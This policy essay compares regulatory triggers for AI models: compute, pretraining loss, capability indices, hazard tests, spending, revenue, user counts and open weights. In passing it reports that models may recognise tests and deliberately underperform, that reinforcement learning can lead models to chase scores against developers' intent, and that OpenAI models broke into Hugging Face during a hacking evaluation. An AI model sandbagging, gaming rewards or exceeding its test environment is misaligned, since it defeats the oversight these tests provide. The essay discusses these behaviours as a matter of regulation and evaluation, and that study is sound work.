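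That guess is also the easiest part to manipulate. A cloud company can count a customer's chip hours, but it can't see how much the customer's methods have improved. A developer that wanted to stay below a limit could understate its improvements, and a regulator would need access to its private research to prove it. Effective compute works better as a developer's own trigger for testing. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase. If the estimate is off by a factor of two, the tests come somewhat early or late, but they still happen.

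### Pretraining loss as a common limit

Pretraining loss requires no assumption about efficiency, because it measures how well the model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". One gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. The loss is the average over all n tokens in a test text:

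L = −(1/n) Σ log pᵢ

If a model gave the actual tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the negative logarithms would be 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss L would be their average, 0.77. Perplexity is e^L, about 2.2 here, which is the uncertainty of choosing between roughly two equally likely tokens. Researchers therefore also call the loss log-perplexity.

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers use this measure to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's own results to start the process, although they show competitors where the company stands. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central passage. Developers would agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit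 until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. One such milestone would be a successor to the current practice of monitoring models' written reasoning.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know which ones. OpenAI is close to that range. 机器之心 reports that, on test code from OpenAI's own codebase, GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 and an unreleased November model has a loss of 0.732. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fitted a trend to OpenAI's released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 about two and a half months after the November model and 0.68 about seven weeks after that.

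Timing is the strongest argument for using loss as a trigger. A developer can measure loss as soon as pretraining ends, before reinforcement learning adds further abilities and months before the finished product can be tested. Developers can also forecast it from much smaller runs, as Gadre and colleagues did.

Loss per token can't be compared directly between companies whose models split text differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose one company's model splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, and another's splits it into 320 tokens with an average loss of 0.625. The total loss is 200 in both cases, so the models predict the passage equally well, but a limit of 0.70 per token would stop only the second company. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters corrects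 for this. The models also have to be tested on the same text, because code is more predictable than ordinary prose. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could build a shared test set fairly easily.

Anyone with enough hardware can measure the loss of a published base model, but only OpenAI can measure GPT-4's. Nobody has published losses for Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4 on the same text. The formula based on 2022 methods predicts a loss of 1.96 for Gemma and 1.90 for a compute-optimal model with GPT-4's compute, so a limit between them would stop only the larger model. Gemma's newer methods may have closed that gap, so a regulator would have to measure both models rather than rely on the formula.

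### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan welcomed the proposal on December 4 and published Anthropic's losses in return, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main one is that it misses everything a model learns after pretraining. 机器之心 reports his figures, with capability measured on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
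|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The three Claude models have the same loss, yet their scores differ by more than ten points. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not o3, which is more capable.

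Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that the companies measure loss on different data and that the capability scores come from different test settings, so the comparisons are sound only between models from the same company. Even among OpenAI's models, part of the lead of o1 and o3 comes from longer reasoning on each question rather than from training. A limit based on loss alone is still inadequate despite these caveats, because users also benefit from that reasoning.

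OpenAI's longer record supports Kaplan. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Epoch AI scores GPT-4 at 126 and GPT-5.2 at 152 on the public version of the index.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on loss. He measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, on code, web text and other data, and adjusted for differences in how they split text. Among models with equal loss, capability still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models. If closed models behave the same way, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts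 that the result would hold exactly under a cap, since developers would put much more effort into the later stages of training.

Developers could also inflate the measured loss. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns zero probability to every token containing the letter Z. Its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but probably not all the subtler ones. 机器之心 lists some that Kaplan is concerned about, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining or adding other training objectives. These could raise the measured loss without weakening the finished model. Customers do not pay for a low pretraining loss, so a developer would lose little by inflating it. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data and, if necessary, train the model briefly to bring out abilities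 its developer had hidden.

Kaplan's most important objection is that a loss limit would push developers toward reinforcement learning. They could take a smaller, cheaper base model and train it much harder in the second stage, or move ordinary next-token prediction into that stage. He thinks this might be more dangerous, because a model can learn to chase scores at the expense of what its developer wanted from a flaw in even one of the thousands of environments used for reinforcement learning. As preliminary evidence, he compares four Claude models that went through similar later training. Those with stronger base models did better in automated audits of misaligned behavior, with scores (lower is better) of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

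Only four models were compared, and Fable 5.2 was also the best of them at recognizing a test, so its low score may partly reflect better behavior under observation. OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which is also a danger because it leaves less for a monitor to read. The evidence does not show which danger is greater. The shift in incentives seems likely either way, and it would favor the models that compute thresholds already miss, which are small models with intensive post-training that uses little compute.

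Larsen and colleagues still support a loss limit as one part of a larger system. They worry that developers would keep discovering better methods without using them, and that those methods could leak or allow a sudden jump in capabilities once the limit ended. Anthropic would instead keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

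### Capability indices

A single benchmark is a poor basis for a lasting law because models soon reach its maximum score. The newsletter Understanding AI describes this happening to MMLU, on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% unless it was trained on the answers. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* estimates that a typical benchmark is useful for one to three years. An index that places old and new benchmarks on a common scale can remain useful for longer.

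The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the core formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and α is 0.1, a model with a capability of 130 should score 27% and one with a capability of 150 should score 73%. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 160, the stronger model should score only 27%.

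Statistical software estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best reproduce all the published scores. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took both tests, because their scores show how much harder one test is. The scale is arbitrary. According to its *FAQ*, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and there is no maximum.

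On this index, Gemma 3 27B scores 130.7 and GPT-4 scores 125.8. A trigger at 128 would catch Gemma and miss GPT-4, the reverse of what the EU compute threshold does. But the scores are uncertain, and Epoch AI gives a range of 120 to 133 for Gemma and 115 to 133 for GPT-4. Because the ranges overlap so much, a provider on either side of the trigger could reasonably dispute its model's score.

Newer small models are clearer examples. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* gives a score of 144 to an Alibaba model with only 3 billion active parameters. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Plus (hosted 397B-A17B)* gives 147 to a much larger model in the same family. If Alibaba trained the smaller one on 36 trillion tokens, as it did its 2025 models, pretraining took about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 7% of the EU threshold. The smaller model still outscores GPT-4 by 18 points. A capability trigger would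 catch it whether Alibaba achieved this by overtraining, distillation or better methods.

However, an average score can hide a small model's weaknesses. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Qwen3.5 27B 42 points on its own index, close to the 397-billion-parameter version's 45, but found that models under 32 billion parameters recall knowledge much less well than larger ones. A single score could therefore overstate the danger of a compact model in biology. It can also understate the danger of a specialized model, since Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ* that such a model may score low while being very capable in its own field. Epoch AI has a separate index for cyber skills, which would suit a law about hacking better than its general index.

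A statute that relied on an index would also have to name the body that calculates the score and fix the version that applies, because scores change as new results come in. Epoch AI scores OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano at 139.8 in one table and at 138.8 in *Interpreting ECI*, so the same model could fall on either side of a threshold of 139. Companies also have their own versions of the index. Anthropic's relies mostly on internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*.

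The biggest weakness is timing, because an index score exists only after someone has trained the model and run it on enough benchmarks. Outsiders can run the benchmarks on an open-weight model, but often only after its release. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* acknowledges that the index covers smaller models less consistently because Epoch gives priority to frontier models. For closed models, outsiders can test only what the developer offers them. Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the company's index in November, seven points more than its best released model, Fable 5.2.

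Developers now want high scores because they attract customers, but a legal trigger would give them a reason to want low ones. They could submit a model for testing with short reasoning or poor tools and sell a better configuration later. Kaplan considers this harder to get away with than inflating a loss, because the developer must either make the product worse or lie about it, and an auditor is more likely to catch the lie.

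### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Regulators care less about general ability than about whether a model can help someone build a weapon or break into a network, and a developer can test for that directly. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry group, describes threat simulations in which novices attempt the main steps of an attack, some with access to the model and some without. The result is the model's uplift:

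uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

Good tests of this kind need many participants. If 10% of novices succeed alone and 20% succeed with the model, researchers need about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is feasible when participants write plans but very hard when they must do weeks of laboratory work. Testers therefore usually rely on exam questions or on plans that nobody carries out, although these are less closely connected to real attacks. Hacking tests are easier to run because a computer can carry out the attack and check the result.

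A good result for the attacker proves that the model has the ability, but a failure proves much less, because the tester may have given the model a poor prompt or the wrong tools. This problem is known as under-elicitation. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) makes separate forecasts for low and high elicitation on benchmarks of programming, hacking and AI research, because the same model does better when someone optimizes its prompts, tools and supporting software. A law that set a pass mark without specifying how much of this effort testers must make would reward them for making less.

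Chance adds to the uncertainty, because a model that fails all five attempts at a task could still have a true success rate as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even 200 straight failures cannot rule out a rate of 1%, and an attacker who made 300 independent attempts at that rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. This is more worrying with compact models because each attempt takes so little compute.

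*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* describes how companies justify releasing a model partly by citing an upper bound on its risk. They can set such a bound only while the model fails tests that are easier than a real attack. Once it passes those tests, they need harder ones or have to justify the release on other grounds.

A model that recognizes a test may also behave differently, such as by following rules more carefully than usual or deliberately doing badly. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of testing and training as loss falls, so tests may become least reliable for the models that most need testing. Evaluators can reduce the problem by using realistic tasks or by training a copy of the model to perform at its best. Anyone can do this training with an open-weight model, but outsiders need the developer's cooperation to do it with a closed one. Anthropic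 and OpenAI have committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's.

Published test results would not have triggered strict duties for either model in the example. OpenAI reported in 2024 that GPT-4 offered at most a mild uplift in planning biological attacks, and Google rated the risk of Gemma 3 helping to create harmful substances as low. The companies used different tests, so their results can't be used to compare how dangerous the models were. Testing is still appealing, because a regulator who trusted the results could have exempted GPT-4 from duties that a 10^25 threshold would impose.

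Tests also come late, because developers can run some of them on partly trained versions but need the finished model with its tools for the full set. Testing can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. OpenAI's models, for example, broke into Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation. Developers therefore need some precautions, such as a secure test environment, before they know the results.

### Using compute to decide whom to test

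A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins, so compute can give the regulator the early warning that capability tests lack. The regulator can then require tests at set points, including before release, instead of first learning about the model from its benchmark results.

Using quick benchmarks to decide which models below a compute threshold need full tests also keeps the cost of testing down. Suppose developers release 1,000 models a year, a full set of dangerous-capability tests costs $500,000, and a quick run of standard benchmarks costs $2,000. Full tests for every model would cost $500 million. If 50 models exceed the compute threshold, testing only those costs $25 million, but a strong small model may go untested. Running the quick benchmarks on the other 950 adds $1.9 million. If 30 of those score high enough to need full tests, the total comes to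 about $42 million, or 8% of the cost of fully testing every model. The prices are invented, but the saving comes from the large gap between them, which is realistic.

The compute threshold would have to be much lower than California's to work this way. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer may be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP on a single run. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP for the quick benchmarks would cover Gemma 3 27B and, on the assumed token count, Qwen3.8-27B. Chips for a run of that size cost about $700,000 at Heim and Koessler's price, so a $2,000 check would add about 0.3%. The developer of an open-weight model would have to run the check before publishing the weights.

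Even that threshold would miss the Alibaba model with 3 billion active parameters, on the estimate above. Random checks of models below the threshold would help a regulator find out whether such cases are common. If 20 of 100 models just below the threshold were dangerous, fully testing 10 chosen at random would have a 90% chance of finding at least one. The regulator could then lower the threshold. If only one of the 100 were dangerous, a sample of that size would miss it nine times out of ten.

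None of these measures accounts for how widely a model can spread. Willison (2026) ran a compressed copy of Qwen3.6-27B on a local computer from a 16.8 GB file. The uncompressed version takes up 55.6 GB, while the larger Alibaba model it beats on coding benchmarks takes up 807 GB. A trigger based on coding ability would treat the two almost identically, although far more people can run the smaller one. Similarly, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4 have similar index scores, but only Gemma's weights are public.

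## Triggers based on the developer, the release and the number of users

The danger from a model also depends on who controls it, whether anyone can download it and how many people use it. Training compute and benchmark scores do not measure any of these. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* sorts the possible thresholds for AI rules into four kinds and compares each with a rule from another field:

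| Kind of threshold | Possible measure for AI | Example from another field | When the developer knows the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Employees or revenue | US workplace rules exempt firms with up to 10 employees from some injury records | At any time |
| Cost | Training compute or its price | Clean Air Act permits for plants that could emit 100 or 250 tons a year | Roughly, before training |
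| Model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products | After training |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | Stricter EU duties for online platforms with 45 million monthly users | After release |

A developer cannot follow a rule about training data if it learns only after release that the rule applies. The California report advises legislators to start from the purpose of the law. Company size is a sensible basis for protecting startups, and test results suit a rule against misuse. The report advises against using training compute alone for any purpose.

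### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that the law cover large AI developers instead of particular models. Their sample wording applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It counts only spending on work toward general models that could reason roughly as well as a typical person, so a bank's spending on fraud detection would not count. The $1 billion figure is illustrative, and legislators could choose another amount or count only spending on compute.

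Small models are one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's main reasons for basing triggers on the developer. OpenAI's o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and a few months later o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both. They think it unlikely that either mini model took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. A company can also run hundreds of copies of a small model as a team, and they see no reason to assume that such a team is safer than one large model.

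A spending trigger can cover a company's models whatever their size. At Heim and Koessler's price, the chips for a 27-billion-parameter model trained on 36 trillion tokens cost about $4 million, but the law could still cover the model if its developer were above the $1 billion spending threshold. The law could also cover dangers that do not come from any one model, such as a spy stealing a training method or an employee sabotaging safety systems.

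A large lab may release many small models, most of them harmless, so a full report on each would waste effort. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company instead report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies across all its models, and file an additional report before a decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a large risk. The law would then not have to define a "new" model, which is difficult when companies constantly modify and combine existing models.

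Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect a spending trigger to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. This is plausible if the trigger is meant to identify the leaders, but less convincing if it is meant to cover everyone who can build a dangerous model. If computing power per dollar doubles every 2.1 years and better methods cut the compute needed sixfold a year, the cost of a given capability falls about 8.3-fold a year. A model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $120 million next year and $14 million the year after.

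### Revenue tests in the state laws

The $500 million revenue test in California, New York and Illinois applies in addition to the compute threshold, so it can only narrow a law's coverage and does not bring in a large company's compact models. Under the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws, the safety framework and transparency reports need to cover only "frontier models".

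Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a compromise that would close this gap. A company that had trained a model with at least 10^26 FLOP, or had spent $100 million on compute to train one, would take on duties for all its risky activities. SB 53 already uses nearly the same trigger to decide who is a frontier developer. California could therefore extend the framework and the reports to every model such a company trains, which would cover large labs' small models without changing the compute threshold.

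The New York State Senate's 2025 bill used a spending test, set at $100 million in total compute costs for frontier models. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amendments that replaced it with California's revenue test. The choice of test matters most for new companies. A lab that raised $2 billion from investors, spent most of it on training and had nothing to sell would meet the old test but not the new one.

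Revenue is easier to check than spending on AI research, since companies already prepare accounts for auditors and tax authorities, while the reported figure for research spending depends on how a company labels its work. The California report warns that a law may fail if companies alone decide whether it applies to them, because many may conclude that it does not. It cites an earlier AI law in New York as an example.

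A company could also try to split its spending among several firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already treat firms under common control as one, and that such splitting would be obvious in an industry with so few leading companies. The states' revenue test includes affiliates for the same reason. The New York State Senate's final text goes further and defines "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". Two companies that divided a training run between them might therefore count as one developer in New York.

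### Startups and foreign developers

In his message vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom wrote that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered (quoted in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). A spending trigger addresses this problem only when a large company builds the small model. If the chips for each training run cost $4 million, a company could do almost 250 such runs a year and stay below $1 billion. The cost of staff and experiments would reduce that number considerably, but a startup needs only one successful run to build such a model.

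The California report's main objection to thresholds based on the developer is that a small organization can build an influential and possibly risky model, and it cites DeepSeek as proof. Common measures of size can also mislead. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by number of employees, while a huge company in another industry that is only trying out AI would look large. Counting only AI spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan do, avoids these errors but still misses a cheap, strong model. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* regards the automatic exemption of smaller developers as an advantage of compute thresholds, but that exemption has the same drawback.

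The triggers can apply to foreign companies. The state laws cover any developer whose models people in those states can use, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording has no nationality limit. But a foreign lab that spends $50 million a year falls below a $1 billion trigger, just as an American one does. If a foreign lab above the trigger ignored the law and had no offices or paying customers in the United States, a regulator would have little to fine, even though Americans could still download the lab's models.

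Ball and Ramakrishnan take this objection more seriously than the one about accounting tricks. They write that if dangerous capabilities spread widely, regulating the leading companies would remain necessary but might not be enough. They admit they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. Strict limits on who may own or use such models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They are more confident about strengthening critical infrastructure against attack, partly with the help of frontier models.

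They wrote this in July 2025 about a possible future. Part of that future has arrived in hacking, where the open-weight GLM-5.3 came close to Claude Mythos Preview. A law that covered only the biggest spenders would now leave out a risk that the law's designers expected to come later.

### The federal bills

Congress has considered several proposals that focus on leading developers. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes the draft's transparency rules as similar to California's and New York's. Frontier developers would also need regular audits from private firms licensed by CAISI, which would judge both whether a company followed its own plan and whether its precautions were adequate. The draft would not directly cover most businesses that merely use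 AI, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026).

The draft would also block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. A state that wanted to add duties for compact models during that time would have to base those duties on how people use the models.

On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill that Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, traces to the June draft. Its requirements would vary with the developer's size, and Obernolte said it focuses on "the largest developers and most advanced models" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Such a bill could cover a large lab's small models if its duties applied to the whole company, but it would do little about a startup's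 small models. As of September 17, House committees had approved eleven AI bills that summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

The executive branch is considering another design, an industry body that would write and enforce rules under government supervision. In the version Lawfare describes, the rules would legally bind all frontier AI developers. Such a body could change its rules faster than Congress can change laws, but someone would still have to decide which companies count as frontier developers.

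### Counting users

The number of users is one of the criteria in the EU act for placing a model below 10^25 FLOP in the systemic-risk tier. Under Annex XIII, the European Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Reaching that number is not enough by itself to put a model in the tier, because the Commission weighs it with the other criteria. The Commission also considers the number of registered end users, but the annex sets no threshold for them.

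A trigger based on the number of users suits a small model behind a popular paid service. The provider can count users from its list of accounts, and the model's low price may attract customers quickly. If thousands of businesses depend on one model, a single flaw could disrupt them all, however little compute the developer used to train it.

The number of registered users is a poor measure of misuse. A downloaded model may have none, so the criterion gives the lowest score to the kind of use that is hardest to control.

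The California report points out that developers of open models may not know how many people use them. Download counts are a weak substitute. Suppose a website counts 1 million downloads of a model. If 90% are repeats or automatic downloads by software, the model might have 100,000 users. But if 20 of those users are companies that each offer the model to 50,000 customers, about 1.1 million people use it. The count also excludes copies that people share elsewhere.

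Better surveys could narrow the range, but they would come too late for open models, which need a trigger that applies before the first download.

### Duties that begin when a developer publishes the weights

Publishing the weights could be that trigger. The developer knows in advance that it will publish, anyone can confirm that it has, and a safety test at that point can still affect every copy. SB 53 partly takes this approach. It counts making a model available for others to copy as deployment, so a developer that publishes a frontier model's weights must release a transparency report first or at the same time. But the duty starts at 10^26 FLOP and is no stricter for public weights than for paid access. The EU, by contrast, waives the documentation duty for many open models in its lower tier.

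A rule could extend the two-stage testing described earlier to every model whose developer publishes the weights, whatever its training compute. Only models that scored high on quick benchmarks would need full tests. The leaderboard that Puri used lists more than 5,000 models. At the invented prices from the earlier example, quick benchmarks for 5,000 models would cost $10 million, while full tests for all of them would cost $2.5 billion.

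Supporters of open models have good reason to be wary of a trigger based on open release. In comments on a draft of the California report, some argued that open release is critical for innovation and makes AI safer and more transparent. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says that independent experts cannot examine the inner workings of closed models, but that people can more easily alter open ones for harmful purposes. If only open models had to pass tests, some companies would keep their weights private and the public would lose the benefits of inspection.

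Another objection is cost, because volunteers and university groups often earn nothing from a model, and paying for even one full set of tests could stop a release. New York's law partly solves this by exempting accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI. However, a university's published weights are as easy to misuse as a company's, so it would be safer to keep requiring the tests and have someone else pay for them.

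Open-source developers could also object that a test achieves little if people can already download an equally capable model from abroad. To address this, a rule could require full tests only for models that score clearly above the best ones already available. Margins of error in the scores would make some cases hard to decide, and specialized models would need their own benchmarks.

These objections are strong against full tests for every open model but much weaker against a $2,000 check. The check would mainly burden hobbyists who publish minor modifications, so the rule would also need an exemption for small changes. The DeepSeek example suggests that a law should define a small change by its effect on benchmark scores rather than the compute it took.

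### Duties that depend on the hardware a model needs

A trigger could also depend on how little hardware a model needs, but neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act has such a trigger. The EU's Annex XIII lists the number of parameters, which largely determines how much memory a model takes up, presumably because a high number suggests a powerful model. A rule aimed at models that are easy to copy would instead count a low number as a reason for concern.

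Suppose a law required full tests for any open-weight model whose weights take up 20 GB or less at 4 bits per parameter. That limit corresponds to 40 billion parameters, which Epoch AI calculates is about the most a 32 GB gaming card can run. The rule would give developers a reason to make models slightly larger, as Japan's fuel economy rules did for carmakers with cars. A 41-billion-parameter model would be exempt, although it needs only half a gigabyte more than a model at the limit and is probably a little more capable.

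Other people could then undo the increase in size. A 50-billion-parameter model takes up 25 GB at 4 bits, but anyone can compress it to 3 bits, which reduces it to about 19 GB with some loss of quality. The developer would have avoided the tests, and the public would still have a model that fits on the card. A law could count the smallest usable version instead, but better compression methods might appear after release.

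Limits based on memory and on running cost can also cover different models. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so at Heim and Koessler's price, a million tokens cost at least about $0.05, close to the $0.04 for a 27-billion-parameter model. But DeepSeek-V3's weights take up about 336 GB at 4 bits, against 14 GB for the smaller model. A limit based on cost would treat the two almost alike, while a limit based on memory would cover only the smaller one. An attacker who could afford to rent a server could use either.

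A hardware trigger therefore adds little to a rule based on publication, and it gives developers a reason to evade it. Knowing a model's hardware needs would be more useful after testing. If tests showed that an open model was good at hacking, a regulator could use the number of people able to run it at home to judge how urgently to warn software makers.

### Four cases

To compare the triggers, suppose a large lab spends $5 billion a year on AI research, has revenue of $10 billion and has already trained one model above 10^26 FLOP. It also has three newer models:

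- A compact closed model with 27 billion parameters took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and has 50,000 registered business users in the EU.
- A closed frontier model took 7 × 10^25 FLOP and has even more users.
- An internal model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and only the lab's own staff use it.

A startup that spends $50 million a year publishes the weights of a 30-billion-parameter model. It trained the model partly on a stronger model's answers. This took 2 × 10^24 FLOP in total, including the compute used to generate those answers.

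The internal model is hard to cover with a trigger based on release or users, but it can still do damage, as the breach of Hugging Face showed. Under the state laws, the lab would have to cover this model in its safety framework and send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Neither requirement would apply if the lab had used 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train the same model.

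No single trigger in the table covers all four models, but a spending trigger for the large lab combined with a publication trigger for the startup would. This combination would still miss a startup that kept a strong model private and sold access to it, though that startup could at least monitor its customers and shut the service down.

| Trigger | Large lab's compact model | Startup's distilled open model | Closed frontier model under 10^26 | Internal model never released |
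|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10^26 FLOP | No | No | No | Yes |
| Training compute above 10^25 FLOP | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Compute above 10^26 FLOP and revenue above $500 million (state laws' heavier duties) | No | No | No | Yes, but no transparency report |
| At least one model above 10^26 FLOP, with duties for the whole company | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI research spending above $1 billion, with duties for the whole company | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
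| At least 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Publication of the weights | No | Yes | No | No |
| Published weights of 20 GB or less at 4 bits | No | Yes | No | No |
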